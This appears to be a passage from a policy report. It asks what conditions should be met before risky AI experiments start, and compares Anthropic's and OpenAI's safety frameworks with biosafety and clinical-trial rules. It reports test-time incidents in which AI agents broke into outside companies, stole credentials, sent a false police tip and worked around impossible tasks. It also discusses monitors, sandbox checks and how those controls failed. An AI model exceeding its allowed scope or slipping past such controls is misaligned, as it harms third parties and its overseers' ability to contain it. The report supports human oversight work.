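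It still barely covers experiments, because the guidelines address services and China's main regulation of generative AI concerns products offered to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that the existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. It proposes requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. In the paper's own analogy, these requirements are closer to a fire-resistant building code than to a fire escape, meaning they are more about preventing an emergency than responding to one.

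A developer should check whether each authority on its contact list has someone who answers at night, and what that person could do within a few hours. A national cybersecurity agency may be able to help that quickly, because it can warn other users of a flawed product or reach a victim through its own contacts. A regulator that accepts reports through an online form can't, but someone still has to file the report, and it should not be the responder who is trying to stop the run.

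## What AI companies' safety documents require before a run starts

The reporting laws apply once something has gone wrong. Developers largely set their own rules for what they must have in place beforehand, some in their frontier safety frameworks and others in more practical documents about monitoring and testing. Anthropic is useful to study in detail because it has published a framework, reports on how it applies the framework, and rules for outside testers, so readers can compare its promises with its practice.

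### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, three days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic changed a good deal about its testing after the summer's incidents, but on December 2 it still listed Version 3.4 as the current policy.

The policy is voluntary and concerns catastrophic risk, which Anthropic takes to mean harm on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is the automation of research, which Anthropic would consider reached if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if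 AI doubled the pace of AI progress. There is no threshold for hacking. A model's break-in at a few companies during a test therefore falls well below the harms the policy covers, although Anthropic can still treat it as evidence of how its models behave.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not commit to following the industry list unilaterally. For the sabotage threshold, it mainly plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

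These reports come too late to serve as a start condition. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may remain in use throughout. It is also unclear whether a model that exists only in training or in a test counts as "internally deployed". One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved an internal research model, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer could probably comply with a rule like this one without ever reporting on such models.

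At Anthropic, a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive also decide on any plans that depend on a Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The officer could presumably keep a training run from starting by withholding approval. But Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant", and the officer's job is to judge how dangerous the work is. The policy does not require the officer to check who will monitor a run overnight, and it does not mention on-call responders, drills or emergency contacts.

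Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would gather the logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or the models themselves. That would be a large improvement on sampling transcripts afterwards. However, the policy lists the plan under the automated-research threshold and gives no date for it. Anthropic sets out such plans more fully in a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The plan also doesn't specify who would act on a finding or how soon.

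### The start condition that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of the policy did contain start conditions. In the first, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required safeguards even for storing a model that had crossed a danger threshold. If Anthropic could not introduce a safeguard at once, however, it could instead act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

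The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, so even the old condition had little to do with being ready for a model that attacks strangers during a test. It does show that a leading developer was once willing to make training depend on having safeguards in place first.

Anthropic dropped this approach in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused for safety while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this had not happened yet. The argument has some force against a promise to stop for months until a hard technical problem is solved, but much less against a rule that somebody must be on call, because a company that already has a rota would lose very little time to its competitors by checking it.

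Anthropic now mostly uses its own judgement about when to pause. Since version 3.1 of its policy, it has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. It commits to delays only for models that have reached the automated-research threshold, and then only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers restrain it at signs of trouble, by choice or because they must. In July, Anthropic chose to stop its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble, though nothing in its policy required this. It is less certain to stop when doing so would be more expensive or the signs are less clear.

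Anthropic has a more general objection to lists of required controls, which it came to regard as "overly rigid". It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe, and leaves developers to decide how to make it. This is reasonable for a risk that nobody knows how to control yet, but exact rules make small lapses easier to detect. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, which it could notice only because the rules set an exact three-month deadline. (It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, so exact rules are also easy to loosen.) Checking whether a named responder was on duty when a run began is likewise much easier than judging whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

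### How Anthropic follows up on strange behaviour

Anthropic's risk reports cover incident response in more detail. The February *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitored its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding product. An AI monitor raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. When someone found strange behaviour, the company was more likely to assemble a well-staffed team if the problem was major, and less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had "no clear path to catastrophe".

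This is a form of triage, but it has no deadlines, and its priorities were a poor fit for the incidents of 2026. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in July came from a tiny share of its runs, and none was a step towards catastrophe, so a busy team applying the stated criteria could have ranked them near the bottom. In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the phrase to "no clear path to a major negative incident". That is a lower threshold, which a break-in at a real company would be more likely to meet.

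In the same update, Anthropic says it expects an investigation to lead staff to reverse the effects of the model's actions, search for and reverse similar actions, and patch the security hole or the monitor. Later they would change the model's training and look for the root cause, and they might inform the public. People do most of this work, partly face to face, and could switch to a different messaging service if a model tampered with the usual one. That precaution is sensible, given how much of OpenAI's internal network its agents had got into by July 19. Anthropic expects to take these steps "when appropriate", but it sets no time limit and names no one who must begin them.

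Anthropic acknowledged in both February and April that it had not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations work. It did test an earlier step by putting five staged transcripts into a day's ordinary traffic, and the second stage of the monitoring system forwarded four of them. This test is the closest thing to a drill in either document, but nobody measured how long a person took to understand a transcript and stop the model.

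In its April update, Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that such a standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". It logged all its reinforcement learning and most of its evaluations, so it could review past activity. But the January intrusion was already in those logs, and nobody noticed it until August.

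Anthropic does set start conditions for other activities. Nobody gets access to model weights until a second employee has approved the request. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that a change to the company's infrastructure would not, for example, let two machines communicate when they should be kept separate. Since the spring freeze, a repaired training environment has needed a new certificate before it can enter another run. Anthropic's engineers are evidently used to waiting for such checks, which protect the company's property and the quality of its training. A similar check could protect people outside the company from its experiments.

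The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the review before internal deployment. Such a review is closer to a requirement for starting a run than a report published afterwards is. But a model normally goes through a good deal of training and testing before employees use it, and the hacking incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

A safeguard listed in a safety document may also not be running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from contractors' chats with the company's models for eleven months. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among the protections for its most capable models. It disclosed the gap in August and downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. Anthropic's policy obliges it to report noteworthy departures from the practices it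 has described, and in that respect the policy worked. Even so, for eleven months either nobody checked that the filters were running on this traffic or the check failed. A start condition would need evidence from the system itself, collected shortly before the run, that the monitor is on and that its alerts reach somebody.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic's most demanding published rules are for other organisations. All four of its hacking incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It resumed external cyber evaluations with these practices in place and says it also follows them internally.

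Most of the practices apply before a test begins. By default, the evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to Anthropic's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox, where the model cannot take them. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model study the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. This trial is closely supervised and runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a model that escapes the first still cannot reach outside systems. Because some evaluations consist of thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length before any of them begin.

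Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved. An agent whose target is offline, or whose task is impossible, will often look for another way to succeed, which may take it outside the exercise. The instructions should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an order still applies if the agent turns out to have access, as happened in Anthropic's own incidents.

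During the test, the live monitor should end any run that goes out of scope and alert a human.

The table compares these practices with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Question | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Practices for outside testers (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover training and internal testing, or only release? | Partly: an officer approves "relevant" development decisions, and Risk Reports cover some models in internal use | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, including Anthropic's own; not training |
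| Does it name responders? | Silent | The monitor should alert "a human"; no role or hours given |
| Does it give anyone stop authority? | The officer and chief executive decide on "deployment or development plans"; silent on halting a run in progress | The monitor should "end the exercise"; silent on who else may |
| Does it require drills? | Silent | The model must attempt an escape beforehand; silent on rehearsing the human response |
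| Does it list outside contacts? | Silent | Silent |
| Is any of this a start condition? | Approval by the officer, based on the assessed risk | The sandbox must be "verified before every evaluation begins"; tasks must be solvable |

The practices for testers include conditions to meet before a run starts, and these seem well suited to preventing incidents like these. Verifying the sandbox before each evaluation would probably have exposed the open internet connection behind all four of Anthropic's intrusions. It might not have helped OpenAI much, because its agents used an unknown flaw in a server they were supposed to be able to reach. A supervised escape attempt would have had a better chance of finding that flaw. Checking that the tasks could be solved could also have helped, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible ones. A tester could do this by keeping a working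 solution for every task, which would be slow for a set of 898 but would only have to be done once.

One provision comes very close to requiring a response capacity. When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester beforehand to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model acts outside its scope. AISI's July test would have been a hard case, because the institute could halt a run quickly but could not reliably detect that one needed halting. Anthropic does not explicitly prohibit tests that fail this check, although that seems to be the purpose.

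Anthropic can enforce its practices by denying model access to testers who do not follow them, but how strictly it checks is unknown. Much of the text lists what testers "should" do, and some of the more laborious steps are only ideals.

Anthropic's practices include little about human response. A monitor that ends runs automatically makes it less urgent to have someone awake to stop the model, but someone still has to find out whether the agent left a script on another company's machine or published a password, and then call that company. A tester could meet every one of the practices even if the monitor's alerts went to an inbox that nobody checked over the weekend.

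The practices also cover only cyber evaluations, whereas the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications came from models doing ordinary things on ordinary websites. Anthropic intends to extend the guidance beyond evaluations and is preparing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

Anthropic is adding controls to the systems that run its models so that employees cannot accidentally start agents with weaker protections than the new ones. These controls may turn out to be more important than any of the written rules, because software can enforce a start condition even when a researcher forgets it. As described, they guard against accidents, so an employee might still be able to bypass them deliberately, and they concern protections such as sandboxes and monitors. Adding a check that a responder is on duty would be a small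 change compared with building the controls.

### OpenAI's incident plan

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 left decisions on safeguards to the company's leaders. Since July, the company has concentrated on what happens after an alert goes off, with its paging system, its 30-minute pause rule, and plans for escalation triggers, decision rights and notices to affected parties.

Together, these measures would cover detection, authority, the means of stopping a run, and at least part of the work of contacting outsiders. That is more standing response capacity than Anthropic has publicly described. However, some of the measures were still only planned when OpenAI announced them, and a plan for responding to alerts does not set conditions for starting a run. Under OpenAI's published rules, a run should end automatically if an alert goes unanswered, but the rules do not clearly prevent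 the company from starting a hacking evaluation while the only person trained to use the stopping tools is on holiday.

The September guidelines come closer to a start condition, because they would let a reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continue only with safety documentation. This would be a full start condition if the documentation had to include the duty roster and the result of a recent drill. As reported, though, the documentation is mainly meant to argue that the run is safe. The word "continue" is also worth clarifying, since it might allow a run to begin while its documents are still being written.

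After July, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back certain experiments until new protections were in place, which is much like a start condition. They did this after the harm had occurred, and the condition applied to restarting experiments. The next step would be to apply the same requirements to experiments that have not gone wrong.

### Procedures that companies do not publish

A public policy that does not mention responders is weak evidence that a company has none. Any large technology firm is likely to have security staff on call. In 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans that included playbooks for investigating alerts, an in-house team with incident response experience, and decoys such as fake model weights to catch intruders. The plans mainly addressed human attackers, but the same staff could respond to an incident caused by a model. Anthropic also covers laws such as California's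 SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and it leaves some details of its monitoring out of public reports so that future models won't learn them in training. Emergency phone numbers and passwords for emergency tools should also stay private.

The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against the idea that companies have working emergency procedures they haven't published. Anthropic promptly halted its evaluations in July, which suggests that somebody had the authority to stop them and knew how to use it. But nobody at Anthropic was watching most of those evaluations, and a working procedure would have ensured that someone was. OpenAI had people on call in June but did not stop the run.

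Outside review could settle some of this, but so far it has mostly examined documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and say it was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a report can judge its reasoning but cannot tell whether a monitor it describes has stopped running, the kind of failure that lasted eleven months with the contractors' chats. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access to information.

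Employees are another possible check. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, protects them from retaliation and informs the board of the reports every quarter. But the policy does not require anyone to be on duty when a dangerous evaluation starts, so a researcher who saw one start with nobody on duty would have no clear breach to report.

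About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its safety policy. The review covers the policy's main procedural commitments and does not assess whether the measures work. That would be a serious limitation for judging an argument about catastrophic risk, but a procedural review is well suited to checking a duty roster. If Anthropic also required a named responder and a tested way to stop the run before any high-risk run could start, the reviewer could pick 20 runs from the past year and ask to see who was on duty for each.

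## What biosafety rules require before laboratory work starts

American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes already have to meet certain conditions before work starts. A scientist at a federally funded university may not genetically alter plague bacteria until a committee has approved the experiment. The university must register with the government before it can hold the bacteria, and to register it must submit an emergency plan. These rules come closer to requiring a standing response capacity than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published, though they leave out one important part.

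The committee rule comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, which makes following its genetic engineering guidelines a condition of its grants. According to *NIH Guidelines overview*, an institution that breaks them can lose NIH funding for such research or need NIH's approval in advance. The registration requirement comes from the select agent rules, federal regulations on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. These apply to anyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work.

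Laboratories also rely on two advisory manuals. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommends best practices, though the CDC recognises that some people use it as a regulation. Outside the United States, the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* serves as a de facto global standard.

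### One experiment from proposal to first day

Suppose a university team wants to give plague bacteria a gene for a glowing protein to track an infection in living mice. The scientist in charge, the principal investigator, begins with a risk assessment. NIH (2024) sorts disease agents into four risk groups and puts plague in group 3, which covers agents that cause serious or fatal disease that may be treatable. The investigator then considers whether the new gene makes the bacteria more dangerous and what the team will do with them. Injecting mice, for example, puts staff at risk of needle pricks and bites.

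The assessment determines which of four biosafety levels the work requires. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design to contain the agent. Adding genes to a group 3 agent usually requires level 3. At that level, air flows into the laboratory, staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors, and they open cultures only inside ventilated cabinets.

Next, the investigator sends a registration document to the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews risky biological work. The document describes the inserted DNA, the organism that will receive it and the planned containment. The committee has at least five members, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the university. Members may not take part in approving their own projects. At OpenAI, by contrast, only senior managers could veto a training run under the September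 guidelines.

The committee independently assesses the containment level and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. It also adopts emergency plans for spills and contaminated workers. Because this is level 3 work, the university must have a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee, inspects laboratories and helps write those plans. The experiment can't start until the committee approves it.

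The plague bacterium is also a select agent, and belongs to Tier 1, the category with the strictest requirements. A university new to such work would have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Anyone who will have access to the bacteria needs a government security check. A university that already studies plague would have most of this in place before anyone proposed the experiment.

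Before work starts, the investigator must give laboratory staff the written protocols, train them in safe technique and in dealing with accidents, and explain any vaccinations or blood samples. The university must run a health surveillance programme because this is animal research at level 3. It can include a record of the agents each person handles, active investigation of illnesses, and blood samples stored at intervals. A stored sample can later show that a worker became infected even if nobody noticed an accident.

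The team also needs to know where to send an injured or exposed colleague. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance document *Incident Response Plan* tells laboratories to inform workers where to get emergency treatment, and mentions treatment centres arranged in advance. Such an arrangement could save a life, because plague can look like flu at first and a doctor who doesn't know where the patient works may not think of it. Antibiotics work much better when given early.

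On the first day of laboratory work, the team has an approved protocol, trained staff, and an emergency plan that lists names and phone numbers. But neither NIH's guidelines nor the incident response rule requires anyone to check that morning that the safety officer is on duty.

### What the select agent rule demands

Section 73.14 of title 42 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Incident response*) requires a laboratory to write an incident response plan based on a risk assessment of its own site, keep the plan in the workplace and let employees read it. The laboratory must submit the plan when it first registers and whenever it renews its registration.

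The plan has to cover theft, loss or release of an agent, discrepancies in the inventory, and security breaches, including breaches of computer systems. It also has to cover ordinary emergencies such as fires, power cuts and bad weather, because these can disable containment and responders may have to enter a room where an infectious agent has been released. Procedures must deal with any animals exposed to the agent.

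The rule then lists what responders need to know:

- home and work contact details for the responsible people, and contacts for the building's owner and security officer where there are any
- each person's role, and the lines of authority and communication
- planning and coordination with local emergency responders
- procedures for rescue, first aid and emergency medical treatment
- the location of protective and emergency equipment
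- evacuation routes, site security and decontamination

These requirements cover most of a standing response capacity. They are weakest on the authority to stop work, because the plan must set out lines of authority but need not let a junior responder halt an experiment against the investigator's wishes. They are strongest on outside contacts, which Anthropic's practices for outside testers do not address.

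Tier 1 laboratories must also plan for what to do if their intrusion alarms fail and how to notify law enforcement of suspicious activity. An AI developer could adopt the first requirement almost unchanged, by planning what happens to an experiment if its monitor stops working.

The laboratory must review the plan every year and after any drill or real incident. It must also hold at least one drill or exercise a year to test the plan, and record how the drill tested it, what problems came up, what the laboratory did about them and which of its registered staff took part. However, the rule sets no time limit for containing a staged release, so a team that took several hours could comply if it recorded the problem and corrected it. The rule also doesn't require the local fire service or hospital to take part, so a laboratory could go for years without testing its most important outside contacts.

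The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) enforces this through inspections, which may be unannounced, and through the power to deny, suspend or revoke a registration. Suspension is a very strong form of stop authority because an outside regulator holds it and can halt all of a laboratory's work with listed agents. But it is slow, so it can't replace a person on site who can close a valve.

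### What has to come first

Only some of these requirements must be met before work starts. For the plague experiment, the table separates those from duties that continue during the work and from advice.

| Requirement | When it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approval, including the containment level | Before the experiment | Condition of NIH funding |
| Staff training, including how to handle accidents | Before the experiment | Condition of NIH funding |
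| Incident response plan with contacts and lines of authority | Before registration | Federal regulation |
| Drill and review of the plan | At least once a year | Federal regulation |
| Health surveillance | During the work | Condition of NIH funding |
| Prompt notice of releases and exposures | After an accident | Condition of NIH funding and federal regulation |
| Detailed practices for each biosafety level | As the risk assessment suggests | Mostly advice |
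| Records of near misses | During the work | Advice |

The rules require each laboratory to have an emergency plan, but they don't require a separate plan for each experiment. This saves a great deal of paperwork, though a plan written two years ago may name a safety officer who has since left. The annual review reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Laboratories don't have to hold a drill before starting work, so a newly registered laboratory could begin its first experiment months before its first drill.

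NIH also certifies and periodically inspects facilities for level 4 work, which covers agents such as Ebola. At lower levels, oversight depends a good deal on how seriously the local committee takes its job.

The manuals leave more to judgement. CDC bases its manual on a risk assessment of each protocol, because no single document could foresee every combination of risks and precautions. Anthropic made much the same argument when it gave up detailed lists of controls in favour of a strong case that a model is safe. But biosafety regulators apply that argument mainly to containment. They let the committee judge how much protection an experiment needs, but they fix the duties to get its approval and to have an emergency plan. WHO puts emergency response and occupational health among the core requirements of its manual, ahead of the heightened controls for riskier work. Tradeline, a trade publication,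 reports that the newest edition of CDC's manual recommends recording near misses.

### Changes since May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the rules for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace an earlier policy on such research. That policy was due to take effect the day after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and institutions had already prepared for it.

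The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. An independent body must review any project that might qualify as such work before an agency can fund it, and the investigator must first submit a risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. Such projects stay suspended until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused. This condition for starting work is unusually strict, and the delay shows one drawback of stopping work before anyone has written the conditions for restarting it.

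The leader of the plague experiment would have to declare in writing whether the work could fall into either category. A glowing protein probably wouldn't make plague worse, so the leader would answer no. The review body may check up to a quarter of these negative answers each year, and an institution can lose its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years if an answer is false. AI developers could copy these spot checks, because they make dishonest or careless answers risky without requiring an outsider to read every proposal.

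The policy also requires investigators to halt research immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function work, and to notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. This trigger is clear and requires only suspicion, but it relies on the investigator, who has the most to lose from stopping, to recognise the problem. The policy adds little about emergencies. The safeguards it lists for the risk plan include cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories and care over publication, but not responders or drills. It also leaves the select agent rules unchanged, and the government acknowledges that stopping dangerous privately funded work would take new legislation.

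A second change, which NIH proposed in August, would replace its guidelines with a policy covering most biological hazards to people, genetically modified or not. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution could not conduct covered research until NIH had approved its written assurance of compliance. The assurance would have to set out lines of authority and contact details for the people responsible, and it would last up to four years. The public could comment until October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

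The draft would also tighten incident reporting. Current rules require institutions to immediately report an evident exposure at level 2 and even a potential exposure at levels 3 and 4, but allow up to 30 days to report other significant accidents. In its table of changes, NIH (2026) proposes that institutions report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including equipment failures in which a backup system worked as intended. They would have to give notice within 24 hours and submit a full report within 30 days. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to report an agent that got through one barrier even if the next one stopped it.

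The draft would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including those too minor to send to NIH. It would also offer a separate, confidential database for near misses. NIH could not use what institutions volunteer there to punish them unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. Having both systems makes sense because publicity pressures institutions to prevent accidents but also gives them a reason not to report minor ones. For low-risk work, one committee member could approve an experiment on behalf of the rest, which would give the full committee more time for dangerous projects.

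### How the system has performed

In June 2014, scientists at CDC, which publishes the American manual, treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that was supposed to kill them. They checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the material from a level 3 laboratory to colleagues at a lower level. A week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator, which meant that dozens of employees might have breathed in live anthrax.

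Nobody fell ill. CDC could offer antibiotics and vaccine quickly, as emergency planning is meant to ensure, but it took several days to work out who might have been exposed. Planning had not sped up detection, which depended on luck. Although CDC advises other institutions, its own review found that the scientists had no approved written plan for the study, which should have been in place before the experiment began.

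An outbreak in Beijing in the spring of 2004 had worse consequences. Researchers at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS, a severe lung infection that had killed hundreds of people worldwide the year before. Chinese investigators traced the outbreak to virus that staff had treated with an inadequately tested inactivation method and then taken out of high containment. One of the researchers, a graduate student, fell ill in late March and travelled by train between Beijing and her home province. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others.

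The authorities did not recognise the outbreak until the second half of April, roughly four weeks after the student fell ill. They then closed the institute and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended at nine known cases. The public health response worked well, helped by experience from the previous year, but the laboratory's own surveillance failed. An employee with pneumonia at an institute that studied SARS should have prompted an immediate alert.

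Both accidents began when people wrongly believed that material was dead and moved it to a less protected place. The level 3 laboratory's barriers did not fail, but the material was no longer behind them. Anthropic and its partner Irregular made a similar mistake when they treated a test environment as offline without checking. In these cases, the most useful start condition would have required evidence that the material was harmless, or that the connection was closed, before anyone acted on that belief.

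In July 2019 the government suspended work with select agents at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, before any known harm to the public. A flood in May 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater, and the laboratory switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors later found problems with that system, as well as staff who weren't following procedures or had not renewed their training. Some research resumed in November 2019, and the rest the following spring.

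This case is the best evidence that the power to suspend a registration is useful. Inspectors found weak containment and stopped work at a prestigious military institute before anyone was harmed. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly interrupted their riskiest work after the harm was done. But the institute's suspension came more than a year after the flood, and its experiments then stopped for months. Inspections can catch problems that last for months, but an agentic trial can start and finish between two visits.

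Smaller accidents are common. In the late 2010s the Select Agent Program received roughly 200 reports of releases a year. A "release" in these counts usually means that an agent got past a primary barrier, such as a cabinet, or a worker may have been exposed. Very few releases involved escape from the building. A CDC review covering 2004 to 2010 counted 639 reported releases, of which 11, fewer than 2 percent, led to a known laboratory infection. None of the infections was fatal or spread to other people.

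Those figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Laboratories report many exposures as a precaution, so most of the people involved might have stayed healthy without treatment, and nobody knows how many accidents go unreported. The figures do show that a regulator can get laboratories to report hundreds of small failures, so it knows much more about those failures than anyone knows about failures in AI testing.

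### What carries over to AI

The requirement to have an emergency plan before getting permission to work is easy to apply to AI. A developer could name its responders, state who may stop a run, list its outside contacts and hold a yearly drill at little cost. Review by people outside the research team would also work for AI, though independent reviewers who understand AI agents would be harder to find than two members of the local community.

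The legal basis for these rules is harder to apply to AI. NIH can impose its guidelines because universities need its grants, but the leading AI companies don't need that money. The select agent rules are a closer model, since they apply to anyone who possesses a dangerous pathogen or toxin. But they depend on a list, and a list of dangerous AI models would need updating every few months.

Biologists also usually know much more about what they are handling. Doctors have treated plague for more than a century, so a committee can assign the experiment to level 3 with some confidence. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Biosafety does have procedures for unfamiliar organisms. NIH's draft would bar a committee from approving work on a new agent until NIH had set its containment level. For an organism assembled from several sources, reviewers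 would start by assuming that every part works as it did in the original. A developer could similarly assume that a new model can do everything its predecessors could, until tests show otherwise. That would set only a minimum, because the danger in a new model lies in what its predecessors could not do. Graded levels would still be useful for AI, but they would have to depend on a model's access to tools and networks as well as on its estimated ability.

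Rules for physical barriers are harder to apply to AI. A door seal that passed inspection last month will probably hold today unless it has worn out or been damaged, because bacteria don't look for gaps. AI agents do, so a sandbox that held one model may fail against the next even if the sandbox hasn't changed. An old certificate is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will hold, and each new model needs a new attack test like the one OpenAI ran before resuming training in the autumn.

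Microbes and software can both copy themselves, but at very different speeds. Plague usually takes days to cause symptoms, which leaves time for a phone call, a hospital visit and a course of antibiotics. An emergency plan for biology can therefore rely almost entirely on people, but in July OpenAI's agents stole working credentials faster than an on-call team could reliably have reacted. AI is easier to contain than an infection in one respect, because a developer can switch off its own computers. That advantage would disappear if a model copied itself to machines its developer didn't control.

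The lack of a check on who is on duty also matters more for AI. A plague laboratory can manage without one because hospitals and fire services are staffed all night anyway, and the laboratory mainly has to make sure they know what they might face. No public service can stop an AI agent at night, so the developer has to provide its own night staff.

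## How clinical trials are watched and stopped

Biosafety committees mostly decide whether an experiment may begin. In a clinical trial, which tests a treatment on people, other groups also watch the results as they come in, and some can halt the trial. A first-in-human trial is the closest parallel to a risky AI experiment, because animal tests can't fully show how people will react. Two such trials seriously harmed participants, in London in 2006 and in the French city of Rennes in 2016, and European regulators tightened their rules after each.

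### Who watches a trial

A trial has a sponsor, usually a drug company, which starts it and takes responsibility for it. At each site an investigator, normally a doctor, runs the trial and looks after the participants. In the United States, a trial must meet two start conditions before anyone receives a new drug. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must approve the trial, and the sponsor must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial.

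The international standard for running trials is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Most of it took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and another annex follows in January 2027. The standard lets investigators suspend the trial at their own site without the sponsor's prior agreement, if they promptly explain why. OpenAI's on-call staff gained a similar power only after the July incident.

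Many trials give some participants a placebo, usually without telling the investigator or the sponsor which ones. This secrecy, called blinding, is meant to keep hopes for the drug from biasing the results, but it can also hide harm. Some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take, so only a comparison of the two groups can show whether the drug causes more of them.

While a clinical trial is running, a data monitoring committee compares the results of its groups. The members are mostly doctors, with at least one statistician, and they see the unblinded results. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone replacement therapy, researchers had planned from the start to watch for breast cancer. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the committee recommended stopping one part of the trial. Each year, about 38 in every 10,000 women on the hormones were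 developing breast cancer, compared with 30 on placebo, a difference no doctor could have noticed among their own patients.

### What the committee's charter fixes

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how data monitoring committees should work. It is a draft that has not yet replaced the 2006 guidance, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an article from Advarra, which sells services for trials. FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research without consent, but strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

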